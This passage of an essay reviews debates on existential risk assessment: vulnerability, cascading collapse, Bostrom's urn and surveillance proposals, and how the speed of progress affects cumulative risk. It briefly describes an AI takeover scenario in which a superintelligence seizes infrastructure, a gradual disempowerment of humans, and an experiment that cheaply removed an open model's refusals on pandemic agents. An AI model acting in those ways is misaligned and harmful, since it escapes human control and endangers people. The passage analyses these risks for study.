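| Ontological: comes with being human on Earth | The body's constant need for food, water and air | Living on a planet with supervolcanoes |
| Passive or indirect: people fail to act, or the link to their actions is indirect | No alternative food supply for a volcanic winter | Overfishing |
| Active or direct: a by-product of what people do | Worldwide reliance on the same few crop varieties | Deforestation |
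| Intentional: people keep it on purpose | Nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false | Keeping weapons that could cause a nuclear winter |

The last row reflects Liu and colleagues' argument that governments accept some danger for the sake of other goals. A nuclear arsenal with no chance of being used would deter nobody. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans, knowing that the city would remain unsafe. People also stay in dangerous places because of history, identity and livelihood.

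The sorting shows where policy can help. Lawmakers can't change the body's need for air, but they can fund research into emergency food or require backups for electricity grids. It also helps explain why Liu and his co-authors call some apocalypses boring. In the historical studies they draw on, civilizations often decline slowly, through many interacting pressures.

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that three trends are making the world as a whole more vulnerable. The first is closer connection, which they compare to tying together a hundred ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. The number of air passengers, for example, rose from 2 billion a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019, which helps new diseases spread. The second trend is a loss of variety, as in the food system's reliance on a few grains. The third is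 dependence on technology that no single person fully understands, such as the industrial farming that now feeds most of humanity. All three trends also protect people from smaller shocks, for example by letting one region's harvest make up for another's, so reversing them would weaken that protection.

Cremer and Kemp extend the objection to how the field frames its questions. Researchers ask whether a hazard such as climate change is an existential risk, and answer by adding up its effects and checking whether they would kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp would instead ask how much climate change raises the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world at the time. They argue that a list that includes only supervolcanoes misses the danger from smaller eruptions, which could be catastrophic if they struck a cluster of vital infrastructure. They also want assessments to include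 response risk, the harm that countermeasures can do, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already does.

They trace the focus on hazards to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed course regardless of what people decide. If dangerous technologies are bound to arrive, there seems little point in asking who builds them or how to reduce people's exposure to them. As a counterexample, they cite a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification. The United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and the treaty seems to have curtailed further research.

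One reply from defenders of hazard lists is that some hazards are too powerful for society's weaknesses to matter much. Liu and his co-authors accept this for a few extreme cases, such as a physics experiment that makes the region around Earth uninhabitable. Many researchers would add an AI system far more capable than people, although how well society could resist one is part of the dispute.

A second answer is that good hazard estimates already allow for vulnerability. Ord's estimate for nuclear war includes a 2 percent chance that a full-scale war would end human potential, and that figure depends on how well survivors could feed themselves and rebuild. Some lists do this explicitly. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report for the UN's disaster-risk office in which Stauffer and colleagues look for hazards that could set off worldwide cascades when combined with matching vulnerabilities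 and exposures.

This answer works for each hazard taken alone, but the list still hides weaknesses that several hazards share. For example, a fragile food supply makes supereruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear wars all more deadly. A hazard list splits this effect across three separate estimates, so it never shows the total benefit of fixing the food supply.

The third answer is that most failures of a fragile society are temporary, and past collapses of civilizations didn't end humanity. Liu and his co-authors reply that once-separate civilizations have now merged, so a collapse that would once have been local could become global. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further, but it doesn't show that nobody would recover. The defenders of the list have the stronger argument here, at least about existential catastrophe. The case for studying vulnerability is much stronger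 for global catastrophe, which is the main subject of Arnscheidt and colleagues.

Neither group of critics rejects hazard lists. Cremer and Kemp write that researchers should keep studying hazards, and Liu and his co-authors describe their typology as a complement to that work. They also warn that reducing one vulnerability can create another, just as a medical treatment can cause a new illness.

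### Catastrophes without a decisive moment

Anyone who estimates the probability of catastrophe within a century assumes that it would happen at a definite moment. Ord makes this part of the definition, describing a true existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the corresponding view of AI the decisive hypothesis. In its standard form, a single superintelligent system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival, gains control of computers, factories and power supplies, and becomes harder to stop with each gain.

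Kasirzadeh also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many AI systems cause smaller harms over a long period. These harms weaken institutions and reinforce one another until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization and rights infringement. Fake images and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust official information don't cooperate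 with efforts to restore order. Because governments are absorbed in their own crises, regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Gradually weakening institutions could raise the risk of collapse even if shocks become no more frequent or severe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a major shock strikes about once every ten years and each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an unrecoverable collapse. The chance of such a collapse over thirty years is then about 0.3 percent. If the chance per shock instead climbs steadily from 0.1 to 10 percent over that period as institutions weaken, the thirty-year chance is about 14 percent.

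One objection to the hypothesis is that past collapses didn't end humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread and economic disruption of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is better evidence of how fast a crisis can spread than of how permanent it would be. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this is a reason to build simulations and early-warning systems, though until they exist, the hypothesis will be hard to test or to turn into a probability.

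The scenario still ends with an event, the cyberattack, which could have its own row in a hazard list. The probability that it causes collapse would depend on how far trust and employment had already declined. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore largely an argument about vulnerability caused by AI.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to existential catastrophe that requires neither a shock nor an AI system that plots to seize power. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these institutions can't function without people. When they wrote, about 60 percent of US national income had gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies catered to people because they had money to spend,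 which most of them earned by working.

If AI systems do most of the work, this link weakens. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to faster competitors. Governments depend less on taxes from citizens' wages, and may become like oil states, which can ignore their citizens because their revenue comes from elsewhere. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising, but a government with automated forces needs their consent less. People might remain comfortable while losing their influence. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities.

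Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions can't be relied on to correct failing ones. Having the state tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, for example, would only move the problem to the state, because citizens who live on state payments depend on the state's goodwill, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Harmful influence can also spread from one institution to others, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape both laws and public attitudes. And every institution has the incentive to replace people with AI at the same time, so none of them is a reliable check on the rest.

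Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out resistance, which can slow it down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have already bargained and gone on strike over AI, and many of the workers it threatens are skilled professionals who may be better able to organize than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely. For instance, the European Union's worker protections may soften a shock that hits the United States harder.

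These examples show that people would probably resist, though not that they would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the effect of early machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI-equipped states to predict and suppress unrest, and countries that hold back to lose out to their competitors. Much therefore depends on whether opposition becomes strong while governments and employers still need people's labour. Jedlička's alternative is not especially reassuring either, since the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

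Another reply is that a hazard list can include gradual change. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord on the risk of a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the process in more detail, as a chain of steps in which AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, it displaces people from paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The paper notes that much of the risk management would have to happen late in the chain, by controlling how AI enters the economy and making sure people's needs are met.

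Gradual disempowerment can therefore have its own row in the list of hazards, but its probability is hard to estimate. Treating it as a straight chain of events leaves out how a weakened state makes the economic problem worse, which is central to the argument. The assessor also has to decide when the loss becomes permanent, and people living through it might not notice when that happens.

### Where the objections lead

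Uninvented technologies are a reason to prefer trajectory-based assessment. The danger comes from technological advance itself, and a total hazard rate can include causes that nobody has named. The estimate may still be poor, but it can at least rise or fall with the pace of discovery.

Cascades and fragile institutions are more a reason to use a third approach, the study of vulnerability. Researchers start with the systems that keep people alive, such as food, power and health care. They ask what would make each system fail, how the failure would spread and how people could restore service. They don't need to forecast technology or even know which hazard will strike. A reserve food supply would help after a supereruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, whatever the probability of each. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend measures of this kind, including backups for critical infrastructure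 and networks that can split into independent parts.

Studying vulnerability doesn't produce a total probability of existential catastrophe, and it offers little protection against a hazard that would overwhelm any society. It also overlaps with trajectory-based assessment when technology creates the vulnerability. For example, aerosol injection is much less dangerous if countries build secure backups before they come to rely on it, so the risk depends on which they adopt first.

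Kasirzadeh's argument about slow AI catastrophe fits best with the study of vulnerability, because the damage it describes is a loss of resilience. The gradual disempowerment argument fits better with a trajectory-based assessment, since each advance in AI reduces the need for people and slower progress would give institutions longer to adapt. But a hazard rate presupposes a decisive moment too, so a trajectory-based assessor would also have to track how much influence people still have. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest possible measures, including labour's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

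Cremer and Kemp's objection about determinism applies to both approaches. A model that takes the growth of technology as given, and estimates only the risk at each level, leaves out the possibility that people will refuse to build something. To meet the objection, a trajectory-based assessment has to treat the technology path as partly a choice, and compare paths on which a dangerous technology arrives late or never.

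## Technological discovery as a source of risk

Several writers argue that continued discovery is a source of risk, whatever researchers find next. Their arguments bear on whether total risk will rise as technology advances.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white and grey balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

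Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an "easy nukes" scenario, in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without explaining why, and that would spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but some of the banned students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Nobody could rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live without glass or electricity under constant surveillance.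 In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

Bostrom's formal hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

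- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
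- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression. Crossing this threshold would be a global catastrophe, but civilization might recover. Bostrom also defines a version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe. He uses the lower threshold because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic political change, which many people would accept to prevent events much less severe than extinction.

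Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization isn't necessarily doomed, because people could change the default condition in time.

### Four types of vulnerability

A black ball doesn't have to be an easy weapon. Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Why devastation becomes likely | Example |
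|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause devastation | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| 2b | A great many actors have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up | Greenhouse gases that warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
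| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who use it in good faith cause devastation by accident | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

A Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. A weapon that destroys a single city can also create this vulnerability if it is easy enough to make. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment.

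Types 2a and 2b do not require anyone to have unusual motives. During the Cold War, each superpower hid missiles in submarines, so neither could expect to destroy the other without being hit in return. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and each would have had reason to fear that the other was about to strike.

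The closest historical parallel to Type 0 is Castle Bravo, an American test of a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only the lithium-6 in the bomb would contribute to the explosion, but the lithium-7 contributed even more, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The yield was almost twice the top of the expected range, so the scientists had also misjudged their own uncertainty. About a decade earlier, physicists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded correctly that it couldn't. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

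A tiny calculated risk can be misleading because the calculation itself may be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicists put the chance that an experiment destroys the Earth at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does, the overall risk is about one in 10 million. That is a hundred times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. But the same reasoning could make almost any experiment look alarming. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) warns against being paralysed by every new hypothesis of this kind, and recommends first checking how many other hypotheses have an equal or higher product of probability and impact.

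The types also differ in when the risk arises. A Type 0 hidden accident is mainly a transition risk because it comes with the first uses of a technology. The other three are mainly state risks because the danger lasts as long as people have the capability and lack protection against it. Bostrom describes these vulnerabilities as opening when a capability arrives and closing when people can afford an adequate defence, so they stay open if none is possible.

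### The urn as arithmetic

Bostrom gives no probability of drawing a black ball, but assuming one makes it possible to calculate the cumulative risk. Suppose that each invention independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a black ball. The chance of drawing none in 1,000 inventions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of drawing at least one is about 63 percent. After 3,000 inventions, it is about 95 percent.

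This result depends on a fixed chance, independent draws and the absence of protective inventions. Changing any of these can make a large difference.

| Version of the urn (invented numbers) | Chance of disaster after 1,000 inventions | After 2,000 inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, independent chance of 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 86% |
| The chance starts at 1 in 1,000 and falls by 0.5 percent with each invention | 18% | 18% |
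| There is a 50 percent chance that the urn has no black balls | 32% | 43% |
| Inventions come in families of ten, all black or all safe | 10% | 18% |
| Protection arrives first for three black balls out of four | 22% | 39% |
| Each invention is safe alone, but 1 pair in 500,000 is disastrous in combination | 63% | 98% |

Disaster is almost certain in the long run because each invention has the same chance of causing it. In the second row, later inventions are less dangerous, so cumulative risk never exceeds 0.2 and the chance of disaster never exceeds 18 percent. If later inventions are more dangerous, disaster comes sooner than in the first row.

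The third row allows for uncertainty about whether the urn is safe. Drawing 1,000 balls without a disaster then raises the probability of a safe urn from 50 to 73 percent. A record without disasters is more useful for estimating the risk of a disaster at Bostrom's threshold than the risk of extinction, because a disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity would leave most people alive to know that it had happened.

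Bostrom accepts that inventions are not independent, and suggests picturing strings between some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags others with it. If related inventions share dangers, there are fewer separate chances of disaster, as in the fourth row. But inventions can also be dangerous in combination. A thousand inventions make almost 500,000 pairs, and 2,000 make almost 2 million, so the danger from pairs grows much faster than the number of inventions.

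Protective inventions can prevent the disaster that a black ball would otherwise cause. For example, a vaccine that arrives before an engineered virus could turn a black ball grey. The order in which technologies arrive therefore matters, which is the basis for differential technology development. Bostrom supports the idea, but notes that it makes no sense if the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He therefore suggests giving the balls textures that offer a clue to their colour before anyone draws them.

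The urn argument alone therefore doesn't establish that devastation is extremely likely. That conclusion also requires evidence that the danger won't dwindle as technology advances and that protection won't keep up.

### Mapping technology in advance

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating invention as a random draw. New technologies build on existing ones through steps of design, testing and improvement that engineers can explain. Ćirković proposes mapping these dependencies in a "tech tree", a term from strategy games, and looking for the dangerous branches before researchers reach them. People could then avoid inventing dangerous technologies instead of waiting to police their use.

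Bostrom calls giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković replies that repairing a car also looks hopeless to someone who sees only tens of thousands of parts. A good mechanic has a mental map of what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail, without knowing every part in detail. Technologists could start a similar map with exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They could add information from patents and expert surveys.

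The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Bostrom's textured balls allow for some foresight. For example, he advises against work on laser isotope separation, a branch of the tree that engineers can already see, because it could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs.

A map of the technologies not yet discovered may be too complex to draw. Ćirković answers that people have wrongly called many things impossible, such as finding out what stars are made of, and puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. This answer is weak because past mistakes about other problems don't show that this one is solvable, as Ćirković partly concedes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it is, since most future technologies may be ones nobody has imagined. Many past developments were far from foreseeable, even to people who tried hard to predict them. The designers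 of Castle Bravo failed to predict a reaction inside their own bomb.

Even an accurate map of future technologies might not let anyone avoid the dangerous ones. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that the parts of technology are too intertwined to suppress one without suppressing progress altogether. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his prediction that any separation into useful and harmful subjects "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade". Governments have restricted some research on nuclear and biological weapons for much longer than that, which is a partial counterexample. Publishing the map could also be dangerous, because it would help anyone looking for a black ball. Szilard faced the same problem in the easy nukes story.

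If someone completed the map, much of trajectory-based assessment would become hazard-based again, because each dangerous technology would have a name and specialists could estimate its risk. The map would also show the links between technologies, which a hazard list lacks. An assessor could see whether a vaccine platform can arrive before the pathogen it protects against, or whether both depend on the same discovery. The remaining trajectory question would be which route through the map carries the least total risk.

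A partial map is more realistic. With one, an assessor could list some dangers separately instead of including them in Ord's row for unforeseen risks, but would still need an estimate for the unmapped region, which the urn roughly models.

### Knowledge that helps and harms

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that a deep understanding of reality is always dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. If so, the useful and dangerous branches might be hard to separate. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. Biologists who want to use viruses to deliver gene therapies have to learn how viruses spread and evade the immune system. Someone who can adjust those properties to help patients can often adjust them to do harm.

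Nielsen acknowledges that this is a rule of thumb. Whether deeper knowledge brings more good than harm depends on how the universe happens to be, so logic can't settle it. Dual-use knowledge can also be more useful to one side than the other. Attack may require far fewer resources than defence in one field and far more in another.

Nielsen's greatest concern is that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. He knows of none today but offers some candidates. One is mirror bacteria, artificial organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognize them, so they could spread unchecked and cause mass extinctions. Another is a simple nuclear weapon. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said he knew of a design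 so simple that he didn't want to describe it. A builder would still need plutonium or uranium.

The case of mirror bacteria supports Ćirković's view as well as Nielsen's. Scientists who were trying to create them recognized the danger before anyone had succeeded, published a warning and gave up the work. In terms of the urn metaphor, they identified a black ball by its texture. Dangers that nobody suspects until they occur, like the lithium-7 reaction, are harder cases.

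Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could quickly uncover recipes for ruin that people would have taken centuries to find, or never found. It could also give a small group the skills of a large team of scientists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, had chemical and biological weapons programmes and killed dozens of people, but its attacks were much less deadly than it intended. Developers can train AI systems to refuse to help with such weapons, but Nielsen cites an experiment in which researchers spent a few hundred dollars to make an openly released language model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. He therefore thinks the power that AI gives people matters more than whether any one system stays under control, and criticizes alignment research on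 those grounds.

A hazard list has no obvious entry for a weapon that AI helped someone discover, but a trajectory-based assessor can include it when estimating how total risk changes as discovery becomes easier.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) proposes asking how vulnerable the world is instead of whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, at huge expense. By 2026, Nielsen argues, bioengineering had made world-changing destruction plausible for smaller groups at much lower cost.

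How dangerous a technology is, represented in the urn metaphor by the colour of a ball, depends partly on the institutions of the society that discovers it. Anyone can start a dangerous fire, but nobody tries to make matches that cannot burn down a house. Societies rely instead on fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades. The United States spent more than 300 billion dollars a year on these measures as of 2014. A cheap source of fire would be much more dangerous in a city of wooden houses with no fire brigade.

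Institutions also affect which technologies people invent. According to Nielsen, the number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will never invent most of them. This leaves people some choice about what to develop, which partly answers Cremer and Kemp's complaint about technological determinism.

Sceptics reply that societies have usually dealt with dangerous technologies as problems appeared. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and a treaty has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. People today have far more destructive power than their ancestors, but they also have courts, elections and the separation of powers. Nielsen agrees that responding to problems as they arise works well for most innovations, and expects it to keep working in the short term. But he doubts that institutions could keep up if AI made discovery ten or a hundred times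 faster.

The historical evidence for the sceptics' view is strongest where early damage was limited and visible. The ozone layer, for example, thinned over years, which gave governments time to negotiate. Such cases are a poor guide to a technology whose first serious misuse could kill billions. Nielsen thinks it very likely that ASI would find recipes for ruin, but gives no estimate of how many exist and admits that people with different expertise have very different intuitions about them.

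### Danger from useful inventions

Technological progress could also cause catastrophe without producing a black ball. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that white and grey balls can become dangerous as they accumulate, because each new system depends on others. He proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the resulting fragility will grow until the chance of a shock large enough to cause complete collapse "approaches certainty".

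The basic arithmetic is the same as for the urn. If a system needs all of its N components to work, and component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, then

probability that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

With 1,000 components that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, the system has a 63 percent chance of failing that year. If every component has an equally reliable backup that fails independently, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. But if a tenth of all failures disable both the component and its backup, perhaps because both came from the same factory, the chance is about 10 percent.

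Shared weaknesses like this are easy to miss. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. Farming has also become more dependent on shared systems. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and the family could borrow from neighbours if something went wrong. Many modern farms depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and a failure in one of these could affect thousands of farms at once.

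Companies also have too little incentive to prevent such failures. A company can lose no more than its own business, so it has no financial reason to spend extra on protecting everyone else. Moderate spending on safety may even make the eventual collapse worse, because if failures become rare but still happen, engineers have more time to build other systems that depend on the weak one before anyone notices the weakness.

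For the hypothesis to hold, at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, must keep trading resilience for efficiency. Society must also lack the spare resources to make systems robust easily, and weaknesses must remain hard to find. Even then, total collapse would occur only if people couldn't go back to simpler systems and failures spread or happened at the same time.

Manheim gives some evidence for each condition, but it is much too weak to support a claim of near-certain collapse. The car industry recovered from its pigment shortage, and computer networks have become very resilient because engineers designed them to be. The same AI tools that let people build more complicated systems might also help them find the weak points. The argument better supports expecting some increase in the hazard rate at advanced technology levels, even if every new invention is useful.

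### Surveillance and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, narrowing the range of human motives, much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. He sees limited promise in the first two. Stopping all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would leave humanity permanently stagnant. Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilization would help only modestly. Cutting the number who would use a new weapon from 8,000 to 4,000, for example, would prevent devastation only if that took more than 4,000 attackers and no more than 8,000. The number required could be anything from one to many thousands, so Bostrom guesses that halving the number of willing attackers would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

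The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings live and pass suspicious activity to human officers, who can send police or a drone. This would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. Such policing mainly defends against Type 1. Type 2a requires global governance strong enough to stop states from attacking one another, and Type 2b requires governance that can make every state limit its share of the damage. Some Type 1 dangers would require both policing and global governance, because a single state that refused to watch its citizens could put everyone at risk.

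Bostrom claims that vulnerability is one reason to build this, and that the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether, on balance, the world should build any of it.

Many critics consider a world government with such powers a greater danger than the one it would prevent. Governments have carried out some of the worst mass killings in history, and a group that captured a world government could use the surveillance to stay in power permanently. Bostrom's low threshold for devastation strengthens this objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that devastation has a 20 percent chance of occurring this century and that civilization would fail to recover in 1 case out of 20. The existential risk is then 1 percent. If worldwide surveillance removed the risk of devastation but created a 2 percent chance of permanent dictatorship,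 it would prevent many deaths but double existential risk.

Bostrom replies that careful design could reduce the danger of abuse. The system might need permission from several independent bodies to operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times could be safer than one that frightened governments rush to build after an attack. It is uncertain how much protection these safeguards would give, since the people in charge might later remove them.

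Surveillance could also create more attackers. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the people who want to destroy civilization. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. His evidence for the size of the effect is thin. By Bostrom's reasoning about halving the number of attackers, Type 1 risk would probably rise only modestly even if repression doubled that number. Ćirković's point still counts against relying on surveillance alone, because a system that missed even a few attackers could fail completely.

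Another objection concerns who would define the threat. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, argues that treating these dangers as national security matters could make them worse, and proposes a security policy that protects all of humankind. Hobson and Corry (2023), in a response with the same main title, ask whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power. States that regard a dangerous technology as a national asset may race to develop it, which is how a Type 2a vulnerability can begin.

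More targeted measures avoid many of these problems. Governments could screen people who work in certain laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that fewer people need their own synthesis machines. Bostrom recommends starting with steps like these, but warns that they cover only some possible black balls. They would do nothing about a weapon made from glass, metal and a battery. Manheim adds that even perfect policing wouldn't reduce the risk from fragile systems, which can fail without an attack.

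The dispute is partly about when to build a surveillance system. Waiting for a specific danger to appear would avoid needless surveillance if no black ball exists. But a worldwide system would take many years to build, and there could be only a few days' warning if someone published an easy way to misuse a new discovery. Bostrom therefore suggests that governments could build the capacity in advance and leave most of it switched off, while admitting that this would give a future dictator a ready-made tool.

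Nielsen agrees that surveillance has been important in making fire, aviation and nuclear technology safer, but wants systems that limit the power of whoever runs them. Some cryptographic methods are already promising. With these, a company that makes DNA could check an order for dangerous sequences while the order stays encrypted, and inspectors could confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. Nielsen says nobody yet knows how to extend such protections to surveillance in general.

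## How the speed of progress changes cumulative risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that even if discovery is dangerous, slowing it down often raises cumulative risk, because a slower civilization spends longer at each dangerous level of technology on its way to a safe one. Their model grew out of an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner alone. They rebuilt it in a December 2024 draft, where they mainly asked whether faster progress lowers risk. In the December 2025 revision, they mainly asked which growth rate carries the least risk.

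### From time to technology

Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. In the simplest version of the model nothing else affects the hazard rate, and technology always advances, so civilization passes through every level exactly once. Cumulative risk is then

H = ∫ δ(A) dt.

The same total can be found by cutting the path into thin slices of technology instead of slices of time. If technology advances at speed s(A) when it is at level A, civilization spends dA / s(A) years in a slice of thickness dA. Putting that in place of dt gives

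H = ∫ δ(A) × 1/s(A) dA.

Speed now appears only in the denominator, so moving faster over any stretch of the path reduces the risk from that stretch and leaves the rest unchanged. Moving faster along a fixed path therefore can't raise cumulative risk.

In an invented example, civilization spends 100 years at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year and 50 years at 0.5 percent, and is safe from then on. Cumulative risk is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, so the chance of survival is 70 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the two stages last 50 and 25 years, cumulative risk halves to 0.175, and the chance of survival rises to 84 percent.

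People living through the faster version might well think it the more dangerous one. It reaches the second stage in year 50, half a century before the slower civilization does. By year 75 it has had a 16 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 7 percent for the slower civilization, whose most dangerous period is still ahead. Until year 115, the slower civilization is more likely to have survived. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations therefore has a reason to prefer slow progress, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in their slides, while someone who cares about the very long run has a reason to prefer fast progress. This reverses the usual assumption that people who care about the very long run should be more cautious.

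Acceleration can raise cumulative risk if it brings forward the dangerous period but not the safe one. If civilization enters the dangerous second stage ten years early but leaves it on the original date, cumulative risk rises from 0.35 to 0.39. A burst of progress followed by a slump can have this effect.

When cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, since removing a finite piece from an infinite total leaves it infinite. A permanent acceleration might help. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If A grows as 1 + t, cumulative risk is infinite, but if it grows as (1 + t)², cumulative risk is 1 and civilization has a 37 percent chance of surviving forever.

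Permanent stagnation is the worst case in this model, because any constant hazard rate above zero is eventually fatal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might have been much lower then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper in the business newsletter 2PM, concludes that freezing progress while danger exists "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That is correct within the model, although at a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, civilization has an even chance of lasting another 693 years.

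### When protection doesn't speed up

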